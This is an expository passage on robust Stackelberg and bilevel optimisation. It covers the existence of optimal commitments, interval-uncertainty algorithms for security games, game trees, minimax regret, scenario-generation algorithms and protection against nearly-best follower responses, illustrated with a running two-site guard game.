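As we saw, a follower who must choose whole numbers can leave the leader without an optimal commitment, even if nothing is uncertain. *The Robust Bilevel Selection Problem* includes another example, which we can describe in terms of land. There are three plots, and the leader and the follower have to buy two plots' worth between them. The leader can buy all or part of plots 1 and 2. The follower can buy any of the three, but only whole plots, and he likes plot 1 best. Plot 1 costs the leader 1 whoever buys it, and the other two cost her nothing.

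If she buys only plot 2, the follower buys plot 1 and she pays 1. If she buys 1 per cent of plot 1 and 99 per cent of plot 2, he cannot buy either of them whole, so he takes plot 3 and she pays 0.01. She pays less as her share of plot 1 shrinks, but if she buys none of it, she pays 1. She can therefore bring her cost as close to 0 as she likes but never reach it.

In the linear problems of Lefebvre and Thürauf, an optimum can fail to exist only if some of the follower's decisions are integers. Even then, there is an optimum if the leader has only finitely many options. If some of her decisions are continuous, there may be none, whether the uncertainty set is finite or continuous.

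With an integer follower and a continuous uncertainty set, there may also be no worst parameter value. Suppose u lies between 0 and 1, the follower chooses the smallest whole number y that is at least u, and the leader's cost is y − u. Her cost is 0 at u = 0 and 1 − u for every other u. It approaches 1 as u falls towards 0 but never reaches it, so no value of u is the worst. A leader with finitely many options can still choose the best by comparing the upper limits of their costs.

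Two-stage robust optimisation can also lack a worst parameter value when the later decisions are integers, but Lefebvre and Thürauf cite a proof by Subramanyam and colleagues that an optimal early decision still exists. In the land example, the leader would leave plot 1 alone if she made the follower's purchases herself. She lacks an optimal commitment only because the follower wants plot 1 and she has to buy a sliver of it to stop him.

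When no optimal commitment exists, the leader can choose one that is nearly as good as any other. Kovács and Kis (2026) do this for road tolls in *On the robust bilevel toll setting problem*, stopping once the guaranteed revenue is within a chosen margin of its upper limit.

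## How robust commitments are computed and how they perform

When each of the follower's payoffs can vary independently within an interval, the leader can find her worst case without checking every combination of payoffs. For each of the follower's actions, she works out the lowest and highest expected payoff it could give him. He can always get at least the largest of the lowest payoffs, so he never needs an action whose highest payoff is no more than that. Any other action could be his best response, because its payoff could be at the top of its range while the others are at the bottom of theirs. Her worst case is therefore whichever of these remaining actions is worst for her.

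In the guard game at p = 0.55, the attacker gets between 0.9 and 2.7 from site 1 and 2.2 from site 2. Either site could be his better target, so we have to keep both, and the leader's worst-case loss is 2.7. At p = 0.6, he gets at most 2.4 from site 1 and 2.4 from site 2. Site 1 is never the better target, so we can drop it, and the leader's loss is 1.2.

### Many targets and several guards

Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, applied this rule to security games with many targets and several identical guards. The leader cannot use a single linear program, because her commitment affects which targets remain. Their algorithm uses binary search to find the lowest achievable loss, calculating at each step how much guarding she needs to keep her losses at or below a given level.

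To keep her loss within a given limit, the defender must guard each target well enough that either an attack there causes a loss within that limit or the attacker never prefers that target. How much guarding the second option requires depends on the payoff the attacker can guarantee himself elsewhere, so the algorithm tries each target in turn as the one that determines this guaranteed payoff.

To check whether the leader of the guard game can limit her loss to 1.5, suppose that site 2 determines the attacker's guaranteed payoff. To lose at most 1.5 there, she has to guard it with probability 0.25, which leaves him 4 × 0.75 = 3. He must then get no more than 3 at site 1, even if a is 6, so she guards site 1 with probability 0.5. The two probabilities add up to 0.75, so one guard is enough. For a loss of 1.1, the same calculation gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.63, which add up to more than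 one guard can provide. Assuming instead that site 1 determines the guaranteed payoff does not make a loss of 1.1 achievable either. The search therefore continues between 1.1 and 1.5, and converges to 1.2.

The algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n² log(1/ε) for n targets and a precision of ε. By comparison, Kiekintveld and colleagues note that Bayesian Stackelberg games are NP-hard. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* cites a proof that finding a robust commitment is also NP-hard when the follower has a general uncertain payoff matrix. The fast algorithm depends on the simple structure of security games, in which guarding one target doesn't change what the attacker gets at another.

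Kiekintveld and colleagues also keep a target if its highest payoff only equals the guaranteed one, because they find it unintuitive to assume that an attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Under their rule, the leader has to choose p slightly above 0.6.

### Games with several moves

Kroer and colleagues extended the approach to game trees, in which each player may move several times and may not see everything the other has done. Their method is a mixed-integer program. For a follower with a single decision, let Lⱼ(r) and Hⱼ(r) be the lowest and highest expected payoffs that action j could give him when the leader commits to r, and let v be the largest of the Lⱼ(r). A yes-or-no variable kⱼ is 1 if we keep action j and 0 if we drop it. In this simple case, the program maximises the leader's guaranteed payoff w subject to

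Hⱼ(r) ≤ v + Mkⱼ,

Hⱼ(r) ≥ v − M(1 − kⱼ),

w ≤ π(r, j) + M(1 − kⱼ)

for every action j, where M is a large constant. If Hⱼ(r) is above v, kⱼ has to be 1, and w can be no more than the leader gets from action j. If Hⱼ(r) is below v, kⱼ has to be 0, and action j no longer limits w. If they are equal, the solver can choose either value of kⱼ and picks the one that is better for the leader, as the optimistic rule requires.

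Further constraints make v exactly equal to the largest Lⱼ(r). If the solver could set v too high, it would exclude actions the follower might choose. These constraints use slack variables like those of Bošanský and Čermák. In the static robust counterpart, such variables were a problem because each needed a single value that worked for every possible payoff. Here every payoff is fixed at its lower limit, so the constraints contain no uncertain numbers.

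In a tree, the value of an action includes what the follower can get from his later decisions. The program therefore calculates the value of every decision point twice, once with all payoffs at their lower limits and once with all payoffs at their upper limits. Its size is at most a small multiple of the size of a program for known payoffs, however many payoffs are uncertain and however wide the intervals, which is what Kroer and colleagues mean by the same asymptotic size. A program with a separate response for every combination of extreme payoffs would need 2ⁿ responses for n uncertain payoffs.

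Kroer and colleagues state that the program computes a robust commitment exactly. This is true if the follower makes at most one decision in any play of the game, but otherwise the program can be too cautious. Suppose the follower can either stop and take 5, or continue and choose between A, which is worth between 0 and 10 to him, and B, which is worth between 3 and 4. The leader gets 0 if he chooses B and 1 otherwise. The program treats continuing as possible because A could be worth 10, and choosing B as possible because A could be worth 0, so it calculates a guarantee of 0 for the leader. But the follower would prefer B to A only if A were worth 4 or less, and then he would do better to stop. He therefore never chooses B, and the leader always gets 1. The calculated guarantee is still safe, because the program includes every response the follower might make as well as some he never would,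 but the leader may overlook a better commitment as a result.

### Tests on poker and a search game

Kroer and colleagues' 2018 experiments used two small poker games and a search game. The first poker game, Kuhn poker, has three cards, one round of betting and a game tree of 55 nodes. The second has four cards, two rounds of betting and 199 nodes. In the search game, the follower tries to cross a network to one of three exits, worth 5, 10 and 3 to him, while the leader moves two patrols. The follower can pause to remove his tracks, and the leader gets 1 if a patrol catches him. The tree has 87,927 nodes with a limit of five moves and 194,105 with a limit of six.

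| Program and interval size | Kuhn poker | Two-round poker | Search, 5 moves | Search, 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bošanský and Čermák, known payoffs | 0 s | 1 s | 13 s | 190 s |
| Robust, 0 | 0 s | 26 s | 1 s | 40 s |
| Robust, 0.01 | 0 s | 548 s | 24 s | 683 s |
| Robust, 0.05 | 0 s | 616 s | 30 s | 910 s |
| Robust, 0.5 | 0 s | 365 s | 64 s | 1,648 s |
| Robust, 1 | 0 s | 42 s | 41 s | 395 s |

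When the payoffs are known, the robust program solves the search games faster than the program designed for them, possibly because it has no separate variable for each end point of the game tree. Even very narrow payoff intervals make the robust program much slower, although they do not make it larger. Solving times fall again for the widest intervals, perhaps because the solver then has to keep almost every action.

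Kroer and colleagues then tested what happens if the leader is wrong about the follower's payoffs. They computed commitments for the five-move search game with intervals of various sizes. For each commitment, they changed the values of the three exits in up to 1,000 combinations, let the follower choose his best response to the changed values, and recorded the leader's lowest payoff.

| Leader's payoff | Size 0 | Size 0.5 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 4 | Size 40 |
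|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.758 | 0.688 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Lowest, changes up to 1 | 0.474 | 0.500 | 0.616 | 0.688 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Lowest, changes up to 2 or 3 | 0.474 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

The non-robust commitment gives the leader 0.842 if the exit values are correct, but she may get only 0.474 if they are off by as much as 1. The robust commitment computed with intervals of size 2 guarantees her 0.688 when the values change by up to 1.

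"Size" here has to mean the full width of the interval. If size 1 meant that a payoff could change by 1 in either direction, the promised 0.758 would hold for all changes up to 1, but the lowest payoff is 0.616. An interval of width 1 only allows changes of up to 0.5. Similarly, size 2 covers changes of up to 1, which is exactly where its guarantee stops. (For the running times, Kroer and colleagues call the interval size a radius in one place and a diameter in another.)

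For changes of up to 2, the commitment with size 2 gives the leader as little as 0.417, which is worse than the non-robust commitment. A robust commitment maximises her worst payoff within the set but does not limit her losses outside it. In the guard game, p = 0.6 is just enough to keep an attacker with a = 6 away from site 1. If a is 6.1, he attacks site 1 and her loss doubles from 1.2 to 2.4.

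In the search game, the leader can get much more protection for a very small reduction in her promised payoff. Increasing the size from 2 to 4 lowers it by 0.021, and in the test she then never got less than promised, even for changes of up to 3. It would make sense to try several sizes before choosing one. But these figures come from a single small network, and Kroer and colleagues checked only a grid of changes, while with a follower the worst case can lie between grid points.

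They also studied followers who look only a few moves ahead and judge the positions they reach with a rough evaluation function. A leader who knows this function can exploit the follower's mistakes. In the two-round poker game, against a follower who looks one move ahead and makes fairly large errors, the leader got 1.50 with intervals of up to 0.1 around his evaluations, 1.33 with intervals of 0.5 or 1, and 0.34 with intervals of 2. Some protection again reduced her payoff only slightly, but too much removed most of what she could gain.

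### Regret instead of the worst case

A robust commitment may concentrate on an outcome that the leader can do little about. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014), in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, therefore propose minimax regret. The leader's regret is the difference between what she gets and what she could have got if she had known the follower's payoffs before committing. Her maximum regret from a commitment r is

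the largest value, for u in U, of V(u) − v(r, u),

where V(u) is the best she could do if she knew u, and v(r, u) is what she gets from r. She chooses the commitment with the smallest maximum regret.

The example has one guard and three targets. The attacker gains between 0 and 10 from attacking an unguarded target and between −4 and 0 from attacking a guarded one.

| Target | Leader's payoff if guarded | Leader's payoff if unguarded | Guarding that maximises the worst case | Guarding that minimises maximum regret |
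|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0.22 |

To avoid any risk of a −7 payoff, the leader has to keep the guard at target 1 all the time, although his presence there improves her payoff by only 1. If the attacker wants target 2, she gets −6 when she could have had 5, so her regret is 11. Spreading the guard's time reduces her maximum regret to 6.2 but lowers her worst-case payoff from −6 to about −6.7, which she gets if the attacker chooses target 1.

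Nguyen and colleagues consider regret the better criterion because it keeps the leader's decision close to the best one, whatever the true payoffs are. Their argument is convincing in this example, where she gives up very little. But a leader who must not exceed a certain loss needs the worst-case guarantee, and a small regret does not help her if even the best decision would have been disastrous. In the guard game the two criteria agree. At p = 0.6 her regret is at most 0.53, reached when a is 2. With any smaller p she risks an attack on site 1 and a regret of more than 1.2.

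Minimax regret is harder to compute, because finding the maximum regret of even one commitment means searching over both the attacker's payoffs and the alternative commitments. Nguyen and colleagues start with a random sample of pairs, each combining possible payoffs with an alternative commitment. They find the best commitment for the sample, search approximately for a pair that gives this commitment a higher regret, add that pair to the sample and repeat. They also use regret to decide which payoffs to ask experts about, since learning a payoff more precisely is worthwhile only if it affects the decision.

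### Adding scenarios one at a time

Lefebvre and Thürauf use a similar loop to find robust commitments when the follower solves a linear or mixed-integer program with uncertain constraints. Their column-and-constraint algorithm starts with a few values of u, called scenarios, and repeats four steps.

1. Find the leader's best decision if only these scenarios could occur. The follower has a separate response in each scenario, and each response must be optimal for him there. Since this master problem ignores all other values of u, it gives a lower bound on her worst-case cost.
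2. Check whether the follower has a permitted response to this decision for every u in U. If he has none for some u, add that u to the scenarios and go back to step 1.
3. Find the value of u in U that is worst for the leader, given her decision. Her cost there is an upper bound on the best worst-case cost.
4. Stop if the lower bound and the best upper bound so far are close enough. Otherwise, add the u from step 3 to the scenarios and go back to step 1.

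The adversarial approach that Gorissen and colleagues recommend for static problems also adds parameter values one at a time. In that approach, each new value only adds constraints on a fixed decision, whereas when computing a robust commitment it also adds variables, or columns, for the follower's response to that value.

In the example where the follower chooses y = |x + u| and the leader's cost is −|x + u|, with x between −1 and 1 and u between −2 and 2, the algorithm might proceed as follows.

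| Round | Scenarios | Leader's x | Lower bound | Worst u for this x | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2, 0, 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2, −1, 0, 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The first decision, x = 0, is already optimal, and the later rounds are needed only to prove it. The lower bound rises towards the true value of 0 but never reaches it, because however many scenarios we add, the leader can find an x whose worst case is not among them. Bringing the bounds within ε of each other takes roughly 1/ε scenarios.

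Lefebvre and Thürauf prove that the algorithm stops with an exact solution if the uncertainty set is finite or the leader has only finitely many options. If the uncertainty set is a polyhedron and the follower's decisions are continuous, it stops after finitely many rounds for any tolerance ε above zero. In that case, the leader's cost in each scenario changes by at most some constant L times the change in her decision. So if the gap is still larger than ε, the newly added scenario also rules out every decision within about ε/(2L) of the current one, which can happen only finitely often before no decisions remain. Lefebvre and Thürauf note that a 2023 doctoral thesis by Xu contains the same algorithm with a weaker convergence result.

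The guard game does not meet these conditions, because a slight change in p can change the attacker's choice and so make the leader's loss jump. If we start from a = 4, the master problem gives p = 0.5, and every a above 4 is then equally bad, with a loss of 3. If we add a = 6, the next round gives p = 0.6 and both bounds are 1.2. But if the solver returns 4.1, then 4.11, then 4.111 and so on, p stays close to 0.507 and the bounds never meet. We can avoid this by always adding the largest of the worst values of a.

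Step 3 is difficult because u is chosen to maximise the leader's cost, while the follower breaks ties in her favour. Lefebvre and Thürauf use Zeng's 2020 method, in which an imaginary adversary chooses u together with a benchmark response that the follower's constraints allow. We then take the response that is best for the leader among those at least as good for the follower as the benchmark. The adversary wants to leave as few responses as possible, so choosing a best response as the benchmark is optimal for him. Step 3 therefore becomes an ordinary max–min problem with the same value.

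In their main test, the leader decides which depots to open, up to two or three may then fail, and the follower assigns customers to the remaining depots according to his own costs. There were 10 to 14 possible depots and 10 to 30 customers. By the counts in their tables, the best version of the algorithm solved 450 of 480 problems within three hours when up to two depots could fail, but only 224 of 480 when up to three could. With 14 possible depots and at most two failures, there are 106 combinations of failures, and the algorithm typically needed about 20 of them. It spent most of its running time on the master problem, which grows with each combination added.

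Because this follower solves a linear program, the conditions for his optimality can also be written as ordinary constraints, which makes the whole problem a two-stage robust one. An existing algorithm for such problems solved fewer than 2 per cent of the cases with two failures. So even when a game can be translated into a two-stage problem, the translation may be of little practical use.

The second test was harder because the follower makes yes-or-no decisions. The leader assigns items to containers before knowing their exact weights, and the follower then decides which items to pack. The algorithm solved every problem with 6 or 8 items. With 14 items and up to two overweight ones, it solved only 13 of 90. It usually needed two to four scenarios, but each round meant solving very difficult problems.

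### Why optimal commitments often sit on a tie

These methods protect the leader only against the errors in her uncertainty set. Other errors can greatly reduce her payoff if the follower is close to indifferent. Bulinski and colleagues proved that the follower is almost always close to indifferent when payoffs are random and the leader's best commitment is mixed.

Their proof considers, for each reply, the set of commitments to which that reply is best. The leader's payoff is linear within each set, so her best commitment in the set is at a corner. If that commitment is mixed, she can change its probabilities slightly in two opposite directions. At least one of these changes must take her out of the set, because she is at a corner, so another reply must also be best at that corner. With randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that the two replies are equally good for her is zero, so one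 of them is worse for her than the other.

For example, suppose the leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and the follower gets 1 if their numbers match and 0 otherwise. The follower is indifferent between the columns when the leader plays each row half the time. If the leader's payoffs are a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the leader is also indifferent to which column the follower chooses only if a + c = b + d, which is almost never true of random payoffs.

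The harm is also seldom tiny. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly at random between −W and W, the probability that her best commitment is mixed and the other reply lowers her payoff by less than D is at most proportional to D/W. Real games do not have random payoffs, however, and the structure of some prevents the problem. In a zero-sum game, for example, ties are harmless because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

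A tie can harm the leader even if she knows the payoffs exactly. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower who has to estimate the commitment from a limited number of past actions. Suppose the leader knows that a is 4 and the attacker has watched the guard for 100 days. At p = 0.5, he sees the guard at site 1 on fewer than 50 days about 46 per cent of the time, and then attacks site 1. The leader's expected loss is about 1.92 instead of 1. Her loss does not improve if he watches for longer, because his estimate still falls below one half about half the time. At p = 0.6, he makes this mistake less than 2 per cent of the time, and her expected loss is about 1.22.

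Muthukumar and Sahai recommend moving the leader's commitment slightly inside the set of commitments for which the desired reply is the follower's best one. The more often the follower has observed the leader, the smaller this move can be, and the leader's payoff approaches what she would get if the follower knew the commitment exactly.

### Guarding against nearly best responses

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, by Gan, Han, Wu and Xu, covers errors of all these kinds by allowing the follower any response that is nearly best. If δ is the most he might give up, his possible responses to a commitment r are the actions j with

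u(r, j) > max over k of u(r, k) − δ.

The leader chooses the commitment with the best worst case over these responses. The strict inequality ensures that an optimal commitment exists. If the follower could also choose actions that are exactly δ worse than the best, the leader might again be able to approach her best value but not reach it.

The reason the response is slightly suboptimal does not matter, so the same protection covers errors in the leader's model. If every payoff in her model is off by at most ε, the follower's true best action can look at most 2ε worse than the best action in the model, so the leader is protected if δ is more than 2ε.

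Suppose the leader of the guard game assumes that a is 4 but allows for δ = 0.8. Site 1 is at least 0.8 worse for the attacker than site 2 if 4p − 4(1 − p) ≥ 0.8, so she chooses p = 0.6 and expects to lose 1.2. This is also her robust commitment for a between 2 and 6, because at p = 0.6 an error of 2 in a changes the attacker's expected gain at site 1 by 0.8.

Gan and colleagues limit how much the leader can lose by allowing for nearly best responses. Suppose that for each of the follower's actions, she has a commitment that makes that action better for him than any other by at least Δ. If all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, she loses at most δ/Δ. The proof mixes two commitments. The nominal commitment, with weight 1 − δ/Δ, makes the desired response at least as good for the follower as any other. The second, with weight δ/Δ, makes that response better by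 at least Δ. The mixture therefore makes it better by at least δ, so the follower has to choose it. In the guard game, Δ is 4 before scaling. With δ = 0.8, a weight of 0.8 on p = 0.5 and 0.2 on p = 1 gives p = 0.6 again.

This protection makes the problem harder to solve. If the follower always chooses an exact best response, the leader can solve one linear program for each of the follower's actions. With the protection, she has to consider which sets of actions might be within δ of the best, and n actions have 2ⁿ subsets. The exact method in the paper checks them all, so it is practical only if the follower has few actions. Even finding a commitment within 1/(2n) of the best value is NP-hard.

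If the leader cannot justify any limit on the errors, she can ignore the follower's payoffs and prepare for every response he could make. In the guard game, she would choose p = 0.75, where she loses 1.5 at either site.

| Commitment | Loss if a is 4 | Worst loss for a from 2 to 6 | Worst loss for any a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, p = 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robust, p = 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Prepared for any response, p = 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

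Preparing for everything increases her loss by only 0.3 compared with the robust commitment here, because there are just two sites and she can make her expected losses at them equal. But Gan and colleagues construct another game in which both preparing for everything and the nominal commitment guarantee the leader a payoff at least 0.25 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the best commitment against nearly best responses.
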